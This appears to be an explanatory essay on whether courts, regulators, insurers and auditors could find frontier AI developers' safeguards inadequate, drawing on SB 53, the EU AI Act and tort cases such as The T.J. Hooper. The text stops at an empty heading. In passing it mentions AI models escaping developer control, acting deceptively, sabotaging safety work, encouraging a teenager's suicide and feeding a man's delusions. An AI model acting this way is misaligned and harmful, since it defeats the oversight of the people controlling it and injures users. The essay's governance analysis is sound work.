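# Courts, regulators, insurers and auditors as judges of whether the AI industry's safeguards are adequate

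## What it means to find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safeguards are the technical and organisational measures they take to prevent serious harm from those models. The developers mostly design these measures themselves and have ended up with much the same ones, so it is hard to tell whether the measures are adequate. A developer that matches its rivals may still be doing too little. Four kinds of institution could in principle judge whether the whole industry's safeguards are adequate: courts, regulators, insurers, and the auditors and standards bodies that hold firms to written requirements.

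### Developers, safeguards and catastrophic harm

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* counts about five to eight such companies, adding Meta and Microsoft to the three named above.

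Most of what outsiders know about safeguards comes from the safety policies that developers publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, some of which are not at the frontier. All twelve developers promise measures against misuse of a released model, such as filters on what users can ask and what the model can answer. Eleven promise to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add protection. Nine say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development. The same parts recur across the policies, but the details differ a good deal. For instance, xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks far more than most.

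"Catastrophic" has a narrower and a wider sense. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the word for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. SB 53 uses the wider sense, which covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The statutory sense is more useful for comparing institutions, because a court or an insurer can count deaths and add up property damage. But it still leaves a lot out. For example, SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

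### Three kinds of shortfall

People who call a developer's safeguards inadequate may mean that they are weaker than its peers' safeguards, that the developer has broken its own published policy, or that no developer's safeguards are good enough, including the leader's. Critics often do not distinguish between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that one company lags behind the others. In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition. If the graders are trusted, these results are enough to argue that xAI is behind.

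Finding that a company breached its safety policy requires comparing the policy with what the company did. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. OpenAI faced a similar accusation in February 2026 over a coding model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that its policy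 required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the policy's wording was ambiguous.

Such disputes now have legal weight, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the policies they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can comply by following a weak policy or rewriting a strong one. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, so continuing development in that situation no longer breached its policy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

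To claim that all developers fall short, one needs a standard from outside the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, based one on risk management practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company with the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, so a developer could match the best of its rivals on every criterion and still meet little more than half of the benchmark.

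The 54% figure does not prove that the industry is unsafe. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they scored the companies' written promises, which may be more or less than what the companies do. Someone who thinks nuclear power is the wrong model for AI will give the figure little weight. But it does show that finding a whole industry's safeguards inadequate requires comparing companies with an outside standard, whereas a ranking only compares them with each other.

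A ranking of AI developers shows how their levels of protection compare with one another, but not whether any of them reaches the level required. If every developer's protection fell by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, even if all of them were now below the required level. The Future of Life Institute asks its panel to grade against "absolute performance standards", so its index provides both a ranking and a verdict on adequacy. On existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks, the best grade was D+ and six of the nine companies got an F.

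Custom, meaning what firms in an industry ordinarily do, is some evidence of what is reasonable, because capable engineers at several companies may have settled on the same precautions for good reason. It would be better evidence if each firm had reached its practice separately, and the frontier developers plainly have not. Stelling and colleagues found several policies that measure risk against competitors. Google DeepMind's, for example, came to allow the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. When every firm sets its precautions by looking at the others, one firm that weakens its precautions lowers the standard for all of them, so their agreement is weak evidence that the precautions are reasonable.

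The developers have a reasonable argument for doing this. Anthropic points out that if one careful company stops while the rest go on, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Its policy therefore separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to do the latter alone. Even if one accepts this argument, the industry's safeguards may still be inadequate, because each company's choice may be defensible given what the others are doing while the total risk is more than anyone should accept. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

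### Who could make the finding

An industry-wide finding is a judgment that what all or nearly all developers do falls short of what is required. Many people already hold that opinion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned in November that the most capable models are advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. The committee's opinion does not oblige any developer to change what it does. Judgments by courts, regulators, insurers and auditors matter because a developer can lose money, permission or customers as a result.

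Courts judge safeguards after harm has occurred. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that negligence law already requires frontier developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care toward the people their activities foreseeably endanger. The level of precaution this duty requires, called the standard of care, can exceed what is customary in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat for lacking a radio, even though tugs did not commonly carry one. A court rules on the parties in front of it, so it would find an industry's safeguards inadequate through a verdict against one developer, based on reasoning that applies to every other developer that does the same.

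Regulators can act before harm occurs and can address everyone at once through a general rule or order. So far the American rules mostly concern disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The main counterpart abroad is the European Union's AI Act. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and government bodies can verify what they say about it, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). The focus on disclosure may change, as California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

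An insurer judges a developer's safeguards through the premium it charges, the losses it excludes and whether it will sell a policy at all. If every insurer refused to cover catastrophic AI losses on any terms a developer could meet, that would be a kind of judgment on the whole industry. It might be an ambiguous one, because an insurer may refuse a risk that is too large or too poorly understood, however careful the customer is.

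Auditors compare what a firm does with written requirements, called audit criteria, such as those that standards bodies write. Auditors could find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate by issuing an adverse opinion on each developer under the same criteria. A standards body could do so by raising its standard, so that developers who met the old version no longer comply. The result depends heavily on who wrote the criteria. Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own policy, and limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN's reporting in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, noted that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed setting up an industry standards body to test advanced models before release.

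The value of these judgments depends on four things. Knowledge means being able to obtain the facts about a developer's models and safeguards, and understanding them well enough to say what more was possible. Timing is whether the judgment comes before or after a catastrophe. Independence means being able to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing money, staff or access that the developers control. Enforcement is what happens to a developer that ignores the judgment. An institution may do well on one of these and badly on another.

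### The unadopted safeguard

Suppose no developer has taken a precaution that would cost a developer $300 million a year and reduce the annual chance that its models cause a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The precaution and all these figures are invented.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.05% |
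| Expected harm per year | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | none | $300 million |
| Expected harm plus cost | $2 billion | $1.3 billion |

The safeguard prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year for $300 million, a net gain of $700 million. It would break even even if it cut the yearly chance of harm by only 0.015 percentage points, less than a third of what the example assumes. This calculation uses only the average loss, so anyone who gives more weight to a small chance of ruin will find the case for the safeguard stronger.

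$2 trillion is two thousand times the property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under SB 53. It is also more than the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic, one of the leading developers, went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Nobody would use such a safeguard because the developer pays the whole $300 million, most of the benefit goes to strangers, and a rival that does without it has $300 million more to spend on its next model. An outsider comparing firms would not notice the gap, because every developer lacks the safeguard and none is in breach of a policy, since no policy mentions it.

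Accident records would not help much either. If five developers each ran the 0.1% risk independently for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 95%. With the safeguard in place everywhere, it would be about 97.5%. A decade without a catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome in both cases, so an observer could infer almost nothing from it about whether the safeguard was in place.

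Industry-wide gaps of this kind exist, though nobody has estimated their cost. When Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, all twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic's July 2026 policy promises something close to this by letting outside reviewers of its risk reports publish anything except confidential information. Before any developer had made such a promise, comparing the twelve companies with one another would not have counted its absence against any of them.

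## Courts and the negligence of a common practice

Anyone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove four things: that the developer owed them a duty to take care, that it took less care than it should have (breach), that this failure caused the harm (causation), and that they suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate (damage). Custom is relevant to breach, because a judge or jury has to decide how much care was reasonable, and the obvious place to look is what other firms in the same business do.

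*Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York decision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, shows how courts normally treat custom as evidence of negligence. Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented apartment when the door, made of ordinary glass, shattered and cut him badly. The landlords' own manager agreed that since at least 1965 landlords who put in new shower glass had used plastic or safety glass. The court held that a jury could find negligence on this evidence, though it ordered a new trial because the first jury had also heard about a statute that did not apply. It took custom seriously because a custom reflects the judgment of many people, shows that the precaution is practical, and gives everyone in the business a chance to learn of the safer way. The court added that custom is never conclusive, because customs vary in merit.

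All of those reasons count against a plaintiff who attacks something the whole industry does. Because no developer has tried the unadopted safeguard, the plaintiff has no example of it working, and the developer can call witnesses to say that several very capable competitors also do without it. Trimarco could prove his point through his landlords' manager, but this plaintiff would have to prove through experts that the safeguard was feasible, affordable and worth having.

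### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia heading north, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank after the tugs had taken off the crews. Four other tugs with similar tows had left Virginia the same afternoon and all put in at the Breakwater. The three of their masters who testified at the trial had all heard radio weather reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but these were the masters' own sets, the one on the *Montrose* was home-made, and neither worked properly.

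In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, held the tugs' owner liable for falling short of custom. One captain had testified that 90% of the tugs working along the coast carried radios. Coxe called this almost a universal practice and concluded that the owner had a duty to supply radios that worked.

The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand denied that there was any general custom of equipping tugs with radios, since only one company did so and the others left it to their crews. Coxe had counted the tugs that carried radios, whoever owned them, while Hand counted the companies that provided them. Hand decided that the lack of a custom did not excuse the owner. A receiving set was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and brought a forecast twice a day. A tug towing half a mile of loaded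 barges has little power to manoeuvre, so it needs the warning more than most vessels do. The master of the *Montrose* had admitted that he would certainly have put into port if he had heard the evening forecast, which established causation.

Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he wrote that a whole trade may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". In his view, some precautions are so imperative that a firm cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omits them too. He also gave no weight to a federal statute that required radio only on larger passenger ships, because it dealt with transmitters for calling for help, not with receiving forecasts.

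A plaintiff suing over the unadopted safeguard would quote Hand's sentence about universal disregard. That sentence carries less weight than it seems to, because Hand did not need it to decide the case. He pointed out that some tugs had radios and some did not, so he could side with the careful firms against the slack ones. *The T.J. Hooper* is good authority that a court may condemn the practice of a whole industry, though the court did not do so in that case.

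Hemel (2016) reports in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that the law professor Richard Epstein reexamined the record of the case and concluded that Hand had been wrong, as did William Landes and Richard Posner. Coxe's findings give them some support, because if nine in ten tugs carried radios, custom favored the plaintiffs and Hand had no reason to belittle it. Epstein's *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) is the main study of the case, and he has continued to defend custom "in a wide range of tort and contractual contexts", as he put it in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*.

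The argument for custom is serious. People who run a business know its dangers and costs better than a judge who hears one case. When the likely victims are also the customers, a firm has a reason to adopt any precaution worth more than it costs, because customers will pay for it or go elsewhere. The barge owner had a towing contract with the tug company and could have insisted on working radios, so if it did not, perhaps radios were not worth the money in 1928.

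This argument is much weaker for frontier developers than for tug owners. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, with no contract and no chance to bargain over safeguards. Landes and Posner take a similar view, trusting custom only where injurer and victim can easily bargain with each other. So even someone who thinks Hand was wrong about tugs could agree that a court should not defer to custom in a suit over an AI catastrophe.

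Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, find later courts citing Hand's principle in fields from construction to software. Yet Hemel, drawing on Landes and Posner, reports that the later cases mostly have not followed his outright rejection of custom as a defence. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, make the stronger claim that custom determines liability, and that this taxes innovators and subsidises firms that copy conventional technology. If they are right, negligence law may be part of the reason the safeguard remains unadopted. A developer that tries something unfamiliar may be liable if it goes wrong, while one that does what its rivals do has a ready defence.

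### Hand's formula

Fifteen years later Hand offered a way of deciding what is required without looking at custom at all. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) was also about a barge, which had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He said that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is in breach if

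B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. For the unadopted safeguard, B is the yearly cost of $300 million and P × L is the $1 billion of expected harm it prevents. Because B is less than P × L, a developer that leaves the safeguard out is in breach, even though no other developer uses it.

The parties would dispute each of these numbers in court. Suppose the plaintiff's expert says the safeguard lowers the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points and the developer's expert says 0.01. On the developer's figure, P × L is only $200 million, so there was no breach. Nobody could settle the disagreement by observation, because the two estimates differ by four catastrophes in ten thousand years. The judge or jury would also choose between them after a catastrophe, when its probability tends to look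 larger than it did beforehand.

Hand himself warned in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the factors in his formula can seldom be measured. American judges rarely ask juries to multiply them, and instead tell juries to decide what a reasonable person would have done. Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* lists the severity of the harm and the burden of precautions among the factors relevant to that decision. The formula is more useful for showing what the parties need to prove than for reaching a verdict.

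It also deals only with breach. A plaintiff must still show that using the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the catastrophe, which means a probability above 50 percent. On the statistics alone, the plaintiff would prove breach by a wide margin but narrowly lose on causation, because the safeguard would prevent half of all catastrophes.

The gap is wider for less effective precautions. One that cut the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.08% for the same $300 million would still pass Hand's test, because it would prevent $400 million of expected harm. But it would stop only one catastrophe in five, and a plaintiff whose only evidence was that figure would lose every time. Evidence about the particular event can fill the gap, as the master's admission did in *The T.J. Hooper*. If records showed that an attacker got through at the point the safeguard covers, the general odds would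 matter much less, but such records may not exist after a large catastrophe.

### Deference to professions

Courts give custom most weight when they judge members of a profession. Hurwitz and Lu explain that a doctor must use the skill and care that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily use, and that the plaintiff normally needs expert witnesses to establish what that is. Under this rule, custom largely becomes the standard of care, so finding a whole profession negligent would almost contradict the standard itself.

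The famous American exception is *Helling v. Carey*. Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists treated her for years without measuring the pressure in her eyes. When they first did so, in 1968, she was 32 and had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age has the disease. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington, quoting Hand, held the doctors negligent anyway because the test was simple, harmless and cheap. It decided this as a matter of law, without leaving the question to a jury.

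The court considered the price of the test but not the burden of its false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged even 1% of healthy patients, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every real case in this age group, and each would need following up. A court could easily make a similar error with an AI safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some from honest researchers, and the value of the work they lose belongs in B along with the developer's costs.

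A survey Jerry Wiley published in 1981 also raised some doubt about the custom itself. It found that many ophthalmologists had already been testing younger patients before the ruling, so the expert witnesses had apparently described the profession as less careful than it was. *Helling*, like *The T.J. Hooper*, may therefore not have involved a precaution that a whole trade had neglected, although the judges in *Helling* believed it did. Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to restore the professional standard, but the state's supreme court held in 1979 that the *Helling* rule had survived.

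English judges begin with *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's actions. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) limited this rule. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The hospital argued that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube in his airway, and that some experts would have supported that decision. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject such an opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis, for example because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. He expected judges to do this rarely, and the boy's family lost the case.

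Lord Browne-Wilkinson relied partly on a case about lawyers, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), which comes closer to a finding against a whole industry than either of the American cases. Solicitors in Hong Kong generally completed property deals by handing over their client's money in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the deeds. In this case the other solicitor kept the money and disappeared. The Privy Council, then Hong Kong's highest court of appeal, found the client's solicitors negligent even though they had done what the rest of the profession did. The danger was obvious, and a small change to the procedure would have removed it.

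*Bolitho* suggests that a judge could ask a frontier developer whether it weighed a safeguard's costs against its benefits, and what it found. A developer whose written analysis came out against the safeguard would be in a fairly strong position, even if the analysis turned out to be wrong. Answering that no competitor uses the safeguard would be much worse, because that doesn't address the risks and benefits.

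### When an industry's inaction becomes negligent

Failing to take a precaution may be acceptable one year and negligent ten years later. English courts had to decide when failing to provide ear protection became negligent, in a long run of claims by workers whose jobs had damaged their hearing. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), men who had worked in shipyards since the 1940s sued their employers. Everyone in the industry had known for decades that the noise made men deaf, but almost nobody had acted. Mr Justice Mustill chose 1963, the year the government published the pamphlet *Noise and the Worker*, as the date from which a reasonable employer would have provided ear protection. The men recovered damages only for the hearing they lost after that date.

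Mustill openly acknowledged the industry's indifference but was reluctant to hold one firm liable for sharing it. He said an employer had to keep up to date, but a court should be "slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow". This approach is much more forgiving than Hand's. Under it, a developer could omit the unadopted safeguard for some years without being negligent, until something such as an official report made it unreasonable to keep ignoring it.

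Official guidance can also protect an industry from a finding of negligence. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned knitting workers in the English Midlands exposed to noise of roughly 85 to 90 decibels. A government code of practice from 1972 had treated 90 as the limit, although experts knew that lower levels would damage some people's hearing. The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until new regulations took effect in 1990. The Court of Appeal moved the date back to the late 1970s, but the Supreme Court restored the 1990 date for ordinary employers by three votes to two.

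The trial judge in *Baker* treated two large companies differently, dating their breach to 1985 because they had understood the danger better than most. He applied the principle from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. Frontier developers usually know more about their own models than any regulator does. If a developer's internal tests had revealed a danger that official guidance did not yet address, the *Stokes* principle would make it hard for the developer to defend itself by citing that guidance.

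### Frontier developers as defendants

Courts would first have to decide whether to treat AI developers as professionals. Bryan Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), and Chinmayi Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), have suggested a professional standard of care for them, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. If courts measured developers by professional custom, as they measure doctors, that standard would make a shared failing harder to challenge, even though its name sounds demanding. The plaintiff would then need to show that the case was a rare exception like *Helling* or *Edward Wong*.

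Hurwitz and Lu give a reason to doubt that courts will apply the professional standard to AI developers. That standard mostly applies to professions that license and discipline their own members. A careless doctor faces both a lawsuit and a medical board, while software engineers in the United States generally need no licence and answer to no board. Hurwitz and Lu also see an argument for applying the standard. Medical device representatives who are not doctors sometimes advise surgeons during operations because they know the device better, and it is awkward to apply an ordinary standard to people who are there for their exceptional expertise. Still, expertise is a reason for a judge to hear from developers, and it does not follow that they should be trusted to set their own standard. Their claim to that trust is weak because, as a group, they have never disciplined a member.

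Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary negligence should remain the main basis for holding frontier developers liable, and he says it is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them now. Other scholars prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Strict liability might compensate more victims, but a court applying it would not need to decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

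Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to the law of negligence, one of which concerns duty. Courts recognise a duty to avoid causing physical injury, but they recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, existing doctrine may leave the customer with no claim against anyone. He would have courts recognise a duty to take care not to release models that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The gap he identifies could be very large in a catastrophe. Much of a $2 trillion loss might come from closed businesses and interrupted trade far from any physical damage, and most of the people who bore those losses could not recover them under the present rules.

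His other proposal is about proving breach. If a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he thinks the plaintiff should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. This would help plaintiffs considerably when the whole industry does the same thing, because they would no longer need to identify a missing safeguard or explain why nobody had adopted it. But other developers would learn less from such a verdict, because they would have to work out which precaution the jury had wanted from the fact that it found the outcome unacceptable.

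Developers also hope that written standards will protect them. The International Organization for Standardization and the American standards agency NIST, among others, have published frameworks for managing AI risk, and a developer that has followed one will tell the jury so. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on standards in technology cases and found that compliance almost never settles whether a firm was negligent, and that non-compliance alone rarely proves it. Their sample is fairly small, but the result fits a long line of doctrine. Courts treat a standard as evidence of what was feasible and known at the time. They do not treat it as a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, unless a legislature has created one.

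In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a trial over Tesla's driver-assistance system, the plaintiffs tried to exclude an engineering standard that classifies driving systems by how much supervision they need. The judge let Tesla rely on the standard, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

AI standards may carry even less weight than most. A custom or standard is persuasive when it reflects lessons from years of accidents, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that AI standards are being written before the accidents have happened. Complying with a statute is not a complete defence either, because courts usually treat statutory requirements as a minimum. A developer could fully follow its published safety policy, as California's SB 53 requires, and still lose a negligence suit because the policy was too weak. Courts can examine the safeguards themselves and not just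 the paperwork, which is an advantage for anyone worried about the whole industry.

### What a verdict settles

If a plaintiff won a case over the unadopted safeguard, the judgment would bind that plaintiff and that developer. Later plaintiffs might be able to hold the same developer to the finding, but not its competitors, because they had no chance to defend themselves. The competitors' lawyers might advise adopting the safeguard, or waiting to see whether the next jury agreed. The competitors' response to the threat of damages would also depend on whether they could pay and whether courts would add punitive damages.

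In the United States, juries usually decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, and they seldom have to give reasons. *The T.J. Hooper* was an admiralty case, which a judge tries without a jury, and English judges sitting alone decided the deafness cases at trial, so there are written opinions to study. An American jury could find a frontier developer negligent without anyone outside the jury room knowing whether the jurors had objected to the missing safeguard, to a different precaution or to the developer's witnesses, and the next jury might well disagree with the verdict.

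Solomon (2014) recounts in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice* that Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted judges to turn repeated jury findings into firm rules. In 1927, in a case about a driver killed by a train at a crossing, Holmes ruled for the Supreme Court that a driver must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later Benjamin Cardozo rejected such a fixed rule. Most lawyers think Cardozo was right, but Solomon thinks Holmes had a better case than people assume. Under Holmes's approach, every frontier AI developer would know what to do, but a judge's rule about a particular safeguard could be out of date within a year.

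Many cases never reach a verdict. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The ruling let the suit proceed but did not decide whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. No court will decide that in her case, because she and the families in four related suits settled in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family and lead a company to change its product, but it leaves no finding that anyone could apply to another developer.

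OpenAI faces a larger group of suits. Ramakrishnan lists one from August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, seven filed on one day that November, and one from December that alleges ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother. These cases may produce the first verdicts on whether a frontier developer's safeguards were reasonable. They concern harm to individual users and the people around them, not catastrophic harms such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a frontier developer's safeguards against catastrophic harm are good enough.

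## Regulators and the power to require more than developers do

Whether a regulator can find a whole industry's safeguards inadequate depends on the duty it enforces. If the law only requires developers to follow the safety policies they publish, the regulator has no grounds to act against an industry that has promised little and kept its promises. Other laws set a minimum level of safety themselves, and a developer that falls below it is in breach even if it has kept every promise and all its competitors fall below the minimum too.

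American car safety law sets minimum standards of this kind. Around 1970 the federal Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit protection that works without any action by the passenger, such as airbags, which almost no car then had. Chrysler and other manufacturers sued, arguing that the department could not demand technology that was not yet available. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) a federal appeals court rejected that argument because Congress had intended safety standards to push the industry to develop new technology. The court still sent part of the rule back because the department had described the crash-test dummy too loosely for manufacturers to know whether their cars would pass. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s.

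The four laws that matter most for frontier developers at present are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general consumer protection law that long predates AI.

| Law | Duty to keep to one's own statements | Floor set from outside | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for commitments the Commission has made binding | Yes, but its height is unclear | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
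| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, through the ban on deception | Yes, through the ban on unfairness | In force, with an AI investigation open |

### The safety duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main safety duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of systemic risk, which includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Under Article 55, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious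 incidents without undue delay, and keep it adequately secure.

The requirements in Article 55 of the EU AI Act don't depend on what competitors do, so they set a minimum standard. But the article doesn't specify how far a company must reduce a risk to have mitigated it. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance, leaves much of this to them by asking each one to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may impose common rules if it finds the code inadequate. For now, it would have to settle how strict the minimum is through decisions about particular models.

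### From information requests to recalls

The Commission's AI Office does most of the supervising. It has a series of powers, and the threshold for each is different.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a company for the documents it must keep and any further information necessary to assess whether it is complying. The Commission does not need to suspect a breach. Refusing such a request can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

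Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the official consolidated text, allows an evaluation to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office does not have to show beforehand that the model is dangerous.

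The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allow the European Commission to demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. A plaintiff in a negligence suit gets documents through the court, but rarely gets comparable access before harm has occurred.

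Under Article 93 the Commission can ask for changes. It may do so "where necessary and appropriate", and the European Commission's *Article 93* lists three things it may ask for:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
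- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

The first item omits Article 55, although that article contains the safety duties. If the Commission wants a company to add a safeguard, its natural route is therefore the second item, which requires it to evaluate the model first. The third item has no threshold of its own beyond "necessary and appropriate", which looks odd for the most drastic measure. In practice, the general EU principle of proportionality would limit its use, since a court would ask whether a milder measure could have worked.

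The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission makes a request. If the company offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission can proceed with its request, and a company that ignores it risks a fine.

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose one, the Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, ignored an Article 93 measure, refused access for an evaluation, or failed to answer an information request properly. A developer accused of negligence might argue that it had only done what other developers did. EU competition law also uses the words "intentionally or negligently", and the Court of Justice applies them there by considering whether the company could have been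 unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive. If the court applied a similar test to AI, the developer's argument would be hard to make after the Commission had asked for a specific measure in writing.

The July rules also let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This requires an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the company has broken the Act. The rules do not require an Article 92 evaluation first, so the Commission could act on a serious incident report within days.

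### The first requests and a spokesman's remark

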